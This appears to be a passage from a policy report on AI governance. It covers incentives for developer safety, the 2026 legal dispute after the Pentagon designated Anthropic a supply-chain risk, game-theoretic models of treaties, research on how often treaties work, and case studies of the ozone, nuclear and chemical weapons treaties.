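The developer in the example gains $50 million from a measure that costs $200 million, so a credit would have to cover 75 per cent of the cost for the developer to break even. The orphan drug credit started at 50 per cent and is now 25. Officials would also have to distinguish safety research from work that simply makes a model better, and the two often overlap. Arbel's proposed discount for customers could be far more expensive. If it were 10 per cent and applied to all of a developer's $50 billion in sales, it would cost taxpayers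 $5 billion a year, 25 times the cost of the measure.

Prizes are cheaper, but the evidence for them is weak. Arbel cites an American workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50 per cent below their industries' averages. Employers must already have a good record to join, so the lower rates don't show that joining made them safer. According to one estimate, the Baldrige award for well-run companies produced benefits worth 820 times its cost, but the agency that runs the award commissioned that estimate.

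Public contracts probably have more influence than medals. The Pentagon grades its suppliers' cybersecurity on three levels, and a company can win a contract only if it reaches the level the contract specifies. Federal agencies impose similar requirements on cloud services, and Claude met them in June 2025. Tomei and colleagues warn that such rules can shut out smaller suppliers. The rules also let whichever officials are in charge decide what to reward.

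### How the Pentagon punished Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power against a developer's safety limits. The facts below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under contracts that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor switch it off. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, and that autumn it asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. It offered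 to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to agree. On that day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems.

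More than 100 other business customers soon contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures took full effect. A loss of $2 billion would be five times the extra sales needed to pay for the safety measure in the example. This is some of the clearest evidence that AI customers respond to news about a developer, but they were responding to the government's anger rather than to any danger from Claude.

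The case for the Pentagon is that an army can't rely on a supplier that reserves the right to forbid lawful operations. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, but it does much less to justify stopping contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

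The courts have disagreed. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier, but found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly, denied the company a fair hearing and misused the supply-chain law.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which companies must challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington. That court rejected Anthropic's challenge on September 25, holding that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed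 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed similar rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. While the ruling stands, a developer that limits military uses of its models risks losing business from defence contractors as well as the Pentagon. But public raters are asking for more restraint. In its July report, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic strengthen its safeguards on military use, though it has no contracts to offer in return.

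## How treaties change behaviour and how often they succeed

Boards, insurers and customers can press a company to be careful, but they have little influence over a government that wants fewer limits on AI, as the Pentagon did. A government may resist limits because it expects a rival country not to adopt them. A treaty can ease that worry by committing several governments to the same limits.

### From negotiation to national law

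Officials negotiate a treaty's text, and their governments then sign it. Signing usually doesn't bind a state to the main terms, although the state must avoid undermining the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. The state accepts those terms by ratifying the treaty, which often requires approval at home. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so the United States has signed several treaties that it never joined. A treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it.

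Adding detailed rules to a treaty can take years. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention set out general duties and left some subjects to later agreements, called protocols. Governments adopted a protocol on illegal tobacco sales in 2012, and it took effect in 2018. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* lists among the main drawbacks of treaties their cost, their delays and the risk that negotiators fail to agree or settle for something ineffective. But a treaty can help a government defend its own laws. The convention was central to Uruguay's case when the tobacco company Philip Morris challenged its packaging rules before an international tribunal.

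A ratified treaty still places its duties on states rather than companies. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016) gives crimes against humanity, for which courts can convict individuals, as one of the few exceptions. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* favours an agreement between governments that every company selling synthetic DNA must screen its orders for dangerous sequences, because one country without screening could become a haven for careless suppliers. Under such a treaty, each government would have to require screening through a new or existing law. A company that ignored the rule would answer to its national regulator, not to the other governments.

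The main alternative to a treaty is to act alone. A government can cap the training of AI models at home and hope that others follow, whereas a treaty lets it offer its cap in exchange for theirs.

### Checking for breaches and responding to them

Uncertainty about whether states are complying is often a major barrier to cooperation, according to *Information and International Agreements* (2010), which analyses nearly 200 treaties. Some treaties rely on governments to report on themselves, while others allow inspections. Intelligence agencies can also use satellites or spies to check compliance, whether or not the treaty mentions these methods.

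No world police force punishes governments that break treaties, so the response is left to the other parties. They can ask for an explanation, offer technical help, or take the dispute to a court or committee if the treaty provides for one. They can also stop honouring their own commitments under the treaty or impose economic sanctions. Sanctions may not work, and *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) notes that almost four decades of research have produced no consensus on what makes them succeed.

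### A game between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between restraining AI development and racing. If both restrain it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they take more risks without gaining an advantage. A state that races against a restrained rival gets 4, and the rival gets 0. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
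| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1, though both would get 3 by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise of restraint doesn't help, because each state would still gain by breaking it.

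Suppose a restrained state imposes a penalty of 2 on a rival that races, perhaps by cutting off its supply of chips. Racing against a restrained rival then yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from restraint, so once both states have adopted restraint, neither gains by switching. But mutual racing is also stable, because neither racer penalises the other and a state that switched to restraint alone would fall from 1 to 0.

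Which outcome the states reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to A on average. Racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when p is above one half. For a penalty of any size F, the condition is

p > 1/F

A penalty of 4 would make restraint worthwhile for A even if it thought there was only a 30 per cent chance that B would also show restraint. A penalty of 1 would never be enough. Poor verification has the same effect as a small penalty. If B would detect racing only half the time, a penalty of 2 would average only 1, and A would do equally well by racing or showing restraint.

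### Barrett's self-enforcing agreements

States themselves have to impose the penalty in the game, and the economist Scott Barrett built a theory of environmental treaties on this point. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he assumes that no outside authority can enforce an agreement, so it will last only if its members find it in their own interest to stay and comply. He concludes that, on this assumption, treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

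In a simple example, ten states can each spend 5 to cut pollution, and each cut is worth 2 to every state, including the one that makes it. No state will act alone, because it would spend 5 to gain 2. If three states act together, each spends 5 and gains 6, for a net gain of 1. If one of them left, the other two would stop, because each would be spending 5 to gain 4, so all three have a reason to stay. A fourth state would net 3 by joining but 6 by staying out, because the other three would make their cuts anyway. The treaty therefore stops at three members, and the ten states have a combined net gain of 45, compared with 150 if they all cooperated.

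Penalties are also harder to apply than the two-state game assumes. A country that cuts off chip sales loses revenue, and the offender can promise to comply if the others drop the penalty. One of Barrett's models therefore relies only on penalties that the members would not agree to cancel once they were due.

A minimum-participation clause can help a treaty get started. With this clause, the treaty binds nobody until a set number of states have ratified it. Suppose the minimum in the two-state game is two. If A ratifies and B does not, A is still free to race and gets 1 rather than 0. If both ratify, both get 3. Neither state loses anything by ratifying first, so they can escape mutual racing without much trust. The treaty still needs a penalty, because without one both states would ratify and then race.

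Almost all environmental treaties have a minimum-participation clause, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), but researchers know little about how well it works. A demanding minimum can also let holdouts block the treaty. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests required 44 named states to ratify it before it could take effect, and 25 years later it still had not.

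Negotiators can also penalise states that stay out. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts its members' trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. *The theory of international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 2005) treats getting states to join as a separate problem from making members comply. It also describes a trade-off between how much a treaty demands and how many states it attracts. Trade restrictions can make it easier to attract members, because a state has more reason to join once its main trading partners have. The state then mainly has to coordinate with those partners, which states do fairly easily, according to *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (Barrett, 2016).

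### A review of 224 studies

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues tried to measure how often treaties work in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), the first systematic review to cover treaties across many fields. Hoffman describes the ten-year project in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that used statistics to estimate a treaty's effects. Under the plan that Hoffman and colleagues published in 2016, two reviewers would independently screen each title and abstract, and pairs of reviewers would then read the full papers and assess their risk of bias. Only 82 studies reported their results in enough detail for the team to combine them. The analysis covered 53 treaties, Poirier says in Nautilus'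 *Do International Treaties Work?*

The studies measured outcomes as different as tariffs and torture, so the team needed a common scale. It had planned to divide each difference in average outcomes by the standard deviation, which would have shown how large the effects were. It ended up using Z-statistics:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error of the estimate

A Z above about 2 means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result, but Z doesn't measure the size of the effect. If one study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, Z is 4. If another finds a cut of 20 per cent, with a standard error of 15 points, Z is only 1.3, although the estimated cut is 20 times larger. The synthesis is therefore better evidence of which kinds of treaty have detectable effects than of how much good they do.

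Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

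Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also seemed to do better, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries.

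The effects were largest when researchers measured them from the signing of the treaty, much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from its entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating a treaty may influence governments more than the legal obligation that follows.

### Whether treaties constrain states or attract the willing

To judge what a treaty achieved, we need to know what its members would have done without it. Scholars were already debating this in the early 1990s, when Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes and others observed that states kept most of their treaties with little threat of punishment. They blamed breaches mainly on vague wording, weak administration and unexpected events. They recommended better dispute settlement, practical help and more transparency rather than sanctions.

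Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that most treaties demand little. They imagine a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money because local orchestras whose rehearsals were cut make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a district that made no cuts. But the local orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

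A deep treaty, in their terms, makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Their model illustrates the difficulty with two countries that both charge tariffs of 100 per cent and can punish cheating by restoring those tariffs for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a punishment of only two periods, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The temptation to cheat also grows in the two-state game when racing brings a larger gain. If the payoff from racing against a restrained rival were 6 instead of 4, a penalty of 2 would leave the racer with 4, and restraint would collapse.

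Political scientists later tested these ideas on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. States that accept it promise not to restrict the currency payments their residents make for ordinary foreign transactions. Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to have restrictions. But von Stein pointed out in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that many signatories had removed their restrictions before signing. Over roughly the four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF itself generally urged countries to sign only after they had cut their restrictions. Comparing signatories with other countries is therefore like running a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. After adjusting statistically for hidden differences between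 the groups, von Stein concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that governments that mean to comply are more likely to sign a treaty, but that signing also constrains them, because they then have more of their reputation to lose if they stop complying when it becomes inconvenient. Changes a government makes in order to sign may also be effects of the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins argued that the adjustment was unreliable, and that most of the gap between the two estimates came from other choices, such as how each model handled time.

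They then paired between 42 and 47 of 66 new signatories with similar countries that had not signed. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions (95 per cent confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1). Their theoretical point is convincing, but the estimate is less so, because the interval is wide and pairing can't remove unmeasured differences. Pairing also excluded about a third of the signatories because no similar non-signatory existed. The rest had barely relaxed their restrictions before signing, so they were probably not typical. The treaty may have constrained them while confirming what many of the excluded signatories had already decided to do.

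### How far to trust the synthesis

Selection could also explain some of the success of trade treaties. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) ran what amounts to a placebo test. They added a variable for membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor, the GATT, to 94 statistical analyses of subjects with little or no connection to trade, such as torture and literacy. Membership had a statistically significant "effect" in 34 per cent of them, compared with the roughly 10 per cent expected by chance. Membership of a treaty on trade in endangered species had a significant "effect" about as often. The usual statistical corrections didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

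These results cast doubt on part of the 2022 synthesis. Two of the largest benefits it reports among studies of social outcomes are that the GATT reduced child labour and made migration easier. Membership may have been more common among countries where those things were happening anyway. But the placebo test left out trade itself, so it doesn't show that trade agreements fail to increase trade. Such agreements may work even without a formal enforcement mechanism, because a country can respond to a broken promise on tariffs by raising its own.

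The finding about enforcement has a similar weakness, because states don't join treaties with penalties at random. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, suggest that democratic leaders may be wary of legally demanding environmental treaties because breaking one would lose them support at home. If only governments that are sure of complying accept a treaty with sanctions, it will look effective even if the sanctions deter nobody. Enforcement is still the most believable of the design findings, since the theory predicts it too. The lack of an effect from transparency is easier to misread. Transparency may do little by itself, but a penalty can't deter a state that expects its violations to go unnoticed.

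Long-term trends can also make treaties look more effective than they are, as Chilton and Posner warn about human rights treaties. If torture is declining worldwide while more countries join a treaty against it, membership will correlate with less torture whether or not the treaty contributed to the decline.

Other errors make treaties look less effective than they are. *Before ratification* argues that a state may change its policies early to encourage a partner country to ratify, so studies that start at ratification miss part of the effect. This might explain why the synthesis found larger effects at signing, even if the negotiations themselves had no special influence. Treaties can also affect countries that haven't joined them. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) finds that the Montreal Protocol prompted research into substitutes for ozone-destroying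 chemicals. If companies in non-member countries used the substitutes too, a comparison between members and non-members would understate the protocol's effect.

The 53 treaties in the synthesis are also a tiny and unusual sample of the more than 250,000 that exist. Statistical studies are easiest where researchers have yearly figures for many countries, as they do for human rights. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some of the treaties without a proven benefit may have been "insufficiently studied" rather than unsuccessful. A treaty's disappointing results also don't prove that a non-binding agreement would have worked better. Four years after the World Health Organization adopted its voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad, most of the informants interviewed in four rich countries reported no significant policy changes because of it, according to *Empirically evaluating the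 WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*.

Statistics are least helpful for security treaties between a few powerful states, because once every state that matters has joined, there is no similar state outside the treaty to compare them with. Inspectors' records, and documents showing what each government had planned to build, are then better evidence of whether the treaty changed their behaviour.

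## Ozone, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties compared

The Montreal Protocol has almost eliminated the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, from secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons have had mixed results. All four cover industries that also make useful products, from refrigerants to vaccines, so none could simply ban a technology.

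### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift upward and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Consumers began to boycott CFC spray cans, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), and the United States banned most such cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

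The original text required rich countries only to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs and then halve them by the end of the 1990s. But members can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list without ratifying anything again, and they soon did. The main phase-out dates, some of which appear in *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, are now:

| Chemicals | Developed countries | Developing countries |
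|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1996 | 2010 |
| Halons, used in fire extinguishers | 1994 | 2010 |
| HCFCs, early substitutes that do less damage | 2020 | 2030 |

The United States applied the limits by giving each producer a yearly allowance that it could sell, and shrinking the allowances to zero. Congress also taxed CFCs from 1990. Governments report their production, imports and exports each year to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty.

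The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members in stages. Members first stopped buying CFCs from non-members, then stopped selling CFCs to them, and later refused to import their refrigerators and air conditioners if these contained CFCs. South Korea exported such goods, and Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) lists the trade rules among the country's reasons for joining in 1992.

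Rich members also pay into a Multilateral Fund, which covers poorer countries' extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Their contributions had reached nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. The Ozone Secretariat reported that members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the next three years, of which only $360 million is new money. It also reported that a technical panel had estimated the need at between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion. The previous three-year budget was just under $1 billion, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*.

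Under the Montreal Protocol, a member that misses a target usually receives help before it is punished. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline, the other members restricted its exports of the banned chemicals, while donors paid to close its factories. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

### DuPont and the substitutes

Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s but wound down the work around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes cost more, so customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal. In 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

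James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont expected a ban to create a profitable market for its substitutes. Edward Parson gives the treaty more of the credit in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). For many uses, good substitutes did not exist in 1987, and the first deadlines prompted research that made stricter deadlines feasible. Dugoua's later finding about research on substitutes supports Parson. Negotiators who wait for cheap alternatives may wait too long, because companies have little reason to develop them until they expect a limit.

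The United States also had an unusually easy decision. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring Americans about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports that the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had acted. The United States, the largest producer of CFCs, therefore gained by cutting them whatever other countries did, unlike either state in the earlier two-state game.

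This makes it harder to say how much the Montreal Protocol achieved. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had cut CFCs in the late 1980s by more than the protocol then required, a pattern that fitted voluntary action. But their study covers only the early years, so it can't show whether India and China would later have given up CFCs without the fund and the trade rules, which seems much less likely.

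The protocol now has 198 parties, including every United Nations member. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. If compliance continues, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. In 2016 the parties extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

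### How scientists caught illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions were rising, although no country had declared any production since the worldwide ban took effect in 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but these leaks should decline over time.

Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan recorded higher CFC concentrations when the wind blew from eastern China. Researchers then used weather models to trace the readings to their likely source, as they describe in the University of Bristol's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*. The region's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year. That explained only 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, and nobody could trace the rest because the network did not cover other parts of Asia, Africa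 or South America, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

China sent inspectors to all 16 of its producers of carbon tetrachloride, an ingredient of CFC-11, and installed equipment to monitor their output, according to the campaign group EIA (2021). It also planned six new testing laboratories. Production appears to have fallen during 2017 and 2018, and *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* concludes that the world probably avoided a substantial delay in ozone recovery. But eastern China may still hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before, mostly in foam, which will leak out over decades.

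The treaty's reporting system had missed the violation because factories that break the law don't report their output. Scientists detected it by measuring the air, and the other members then pressured China but did not penalize it. Carbon tetrachloride is harder to police because companies are still allowed to use it to make other chemicals. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year. At their November 2026 meeting, the members could not agree on new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

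### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and treats its members unequally. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises never to acquire such weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. A member can leave by giving three months' notice and stating which extraordinary events have endangered its interests.

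The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks only the non-nuclear states' side of the bargain. These states declare and keep accounts of their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with what they can weigh and sample, put seals on containers, and install cameras. They aim to detect quickly whether a state has diverted enough material for a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. National law requires private companies, such as those that run enrichment plants, to admit the inspectors.

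Accounting for declared nuclear material can't reveal a plant that a government never declared. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear complex in the 1980s and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same complex.

The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare far more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for dust that may contain traces of enriched uranium. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but the treaty doesn't require it, so a government with something to hide can refuse.

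### North Korea and Iran

In 1992 the inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused further access and announced that it would leave the treaty, then agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors. That deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. It has tested five more since then, despite the severe sanctions that followed the first test.

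Iran's case shows how much the penalty depends on agreement among the great powers. In 2006, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council, which imposed several rounds of sanctions. Iran accepted closer inspection and limits on its enrichment in a 2015 deal. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then went well beyond the limits.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA board again found Iran in breach, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). The United States joined the attack later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. It has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg of highly enriched uranium survived, according to Radio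 Farda's *شورای حکام آژانس پرونده هسته‌ای ایران را به شورای امنیت سازمان ملل*. Iran could make several bombs from that amount if it enriched the material further, and inspectors can't confirm where it is.

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to 3. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council will probably do nothing, since Russia and China oppose the decision and can veto any action. Iran says it refuses to admit inspectors because of the attacks, and argues that safe access to the bombed sites is physically impossible.

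Iran was still a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in late November. Its Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, had asked the authorities on November 12 to consider leaving, according to *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026). Eleven days later, *Fars* (Парламентская газета, 2026) quoted the head of parliament's national security committee as ready to pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided to leave. Iranian hardliners can point out that Iran's enemies bombed it while it was a member, and that North Korea built a nuclear weapon after leaving.

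The treaty's other members are also struggling to agree. Their review conference ended in May 2026 without a final document, for the third time in a row. The United States wanted a sentence singling out Iran, while Iran wanted one condemning the attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that such conferences should stop focusing on regional disputes. A failed conference leaves members' legal duties unchanged but makes it harder to add new ones. The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

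### How much restraint the NPT caused

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors then checked its account of the program.

Most countries may never have wanted nuclear weapons, so the gap between the forecast and the outcome does not measure the treaty's effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how willing each state was to join treaties in general, and compared states with similar estimates. Members of the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The adjustment is sensible, but a government's general attitude to treaties may be a poor guide to how much it wants nuclear weapons.

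Other scholars give more credit to American power. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that, since the late 1970s, the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from seeking nuclear weapons. Most of the countries that went ahead had little trade or aid to lose. In South Korea, pressure and the treaty worked together. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 but kept trying to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium. It gave up the purchase the next year, after the United States threatened to reconsider their whole relationship, including its military protection.

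The technical assistance offered as part of the bargain may even have helped some states towards a bomb. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) that countries that received more of certain kinds of IAEA technical help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The link isn't necessarily causal, since countries that already wanted a bomb may have asked for more help. But the help could have contributed, because civilian and military programmes need some of the same skills.

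The treaty probably worked mainly by giving powerful states a common rule to enforce. American officials could tell an ally that it was breaking a promise to other countries, and inspectors could supply evidence. Such pressure and evidence had little effect when the offender did not need American support or when another great power protected it.

The penalty for staying out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has also weakened. After India used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to control sales. They later agreed not to supply countries that did not accept full inspections. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty.

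### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, storage and use of chemical weapons. Unlike the NPT, it applies the same ban to every member and requires them all to destroy any chemical weapons they have. It has 193 members. Egypt and North Korea have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with a staff of about 500, checks compliance with the chemical weapons treaty. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023. The original deadline was 2007, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia missed the later date by five years and the United States by 11, but neither faced a penalty. Both had destroyed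 most of their weapons by 2012, and burning or neutralising the rest safely was slow and expensive.

The convention reaches much further into private industry than the other weapons treaties. It groups chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely companies use them:

| Group | Example | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and close relatives, few peaceful uses | Sarin | Tiny permitted quantities, regular inspection |
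| Schedule 2: ingredients with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Yearly declarations, inspection of larger users at 48 hours' notice |
| Schedule 3: chemicals made in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | Yearly declarations above 30 tonnes, possible inspection above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | Declaration of larger plants, occasional inspection |

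Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year, out of roughly 5,000 open to inspection. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average site about once in 20 years, though they visit riskier sites more often. Any member can also demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. No member has ever done so, perhaps because a fruitless search would embarrass the accuser and invite retaliation.

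American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it regulated them, because its trade rules would hurt their exports if the United States did not join. Members would soon stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members and restrict other sales. The companies' trade association warned that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. It helped to design inspections that protected commercial secrets, and it lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997.

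### Chemical attacks in Syria

Syria stayed outside the convention until 2013, when a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia helped arrange a deal under which Syria would join and give up its weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW verified their destruction by early 2016. The deal removed most of a large arsenal during a civil war, and bombing could hardly have done that safely.

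But Syria had not declared everything. Government forces went on using chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, and in April 2017 they killed dozens of people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun. International investigators blamed the government, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. In 2018 the convention's members gave the OPCW itself the power to name those responsible. Three years later they suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. The heavier penalties, including American, British and French air strikes, came from outside the treaty.

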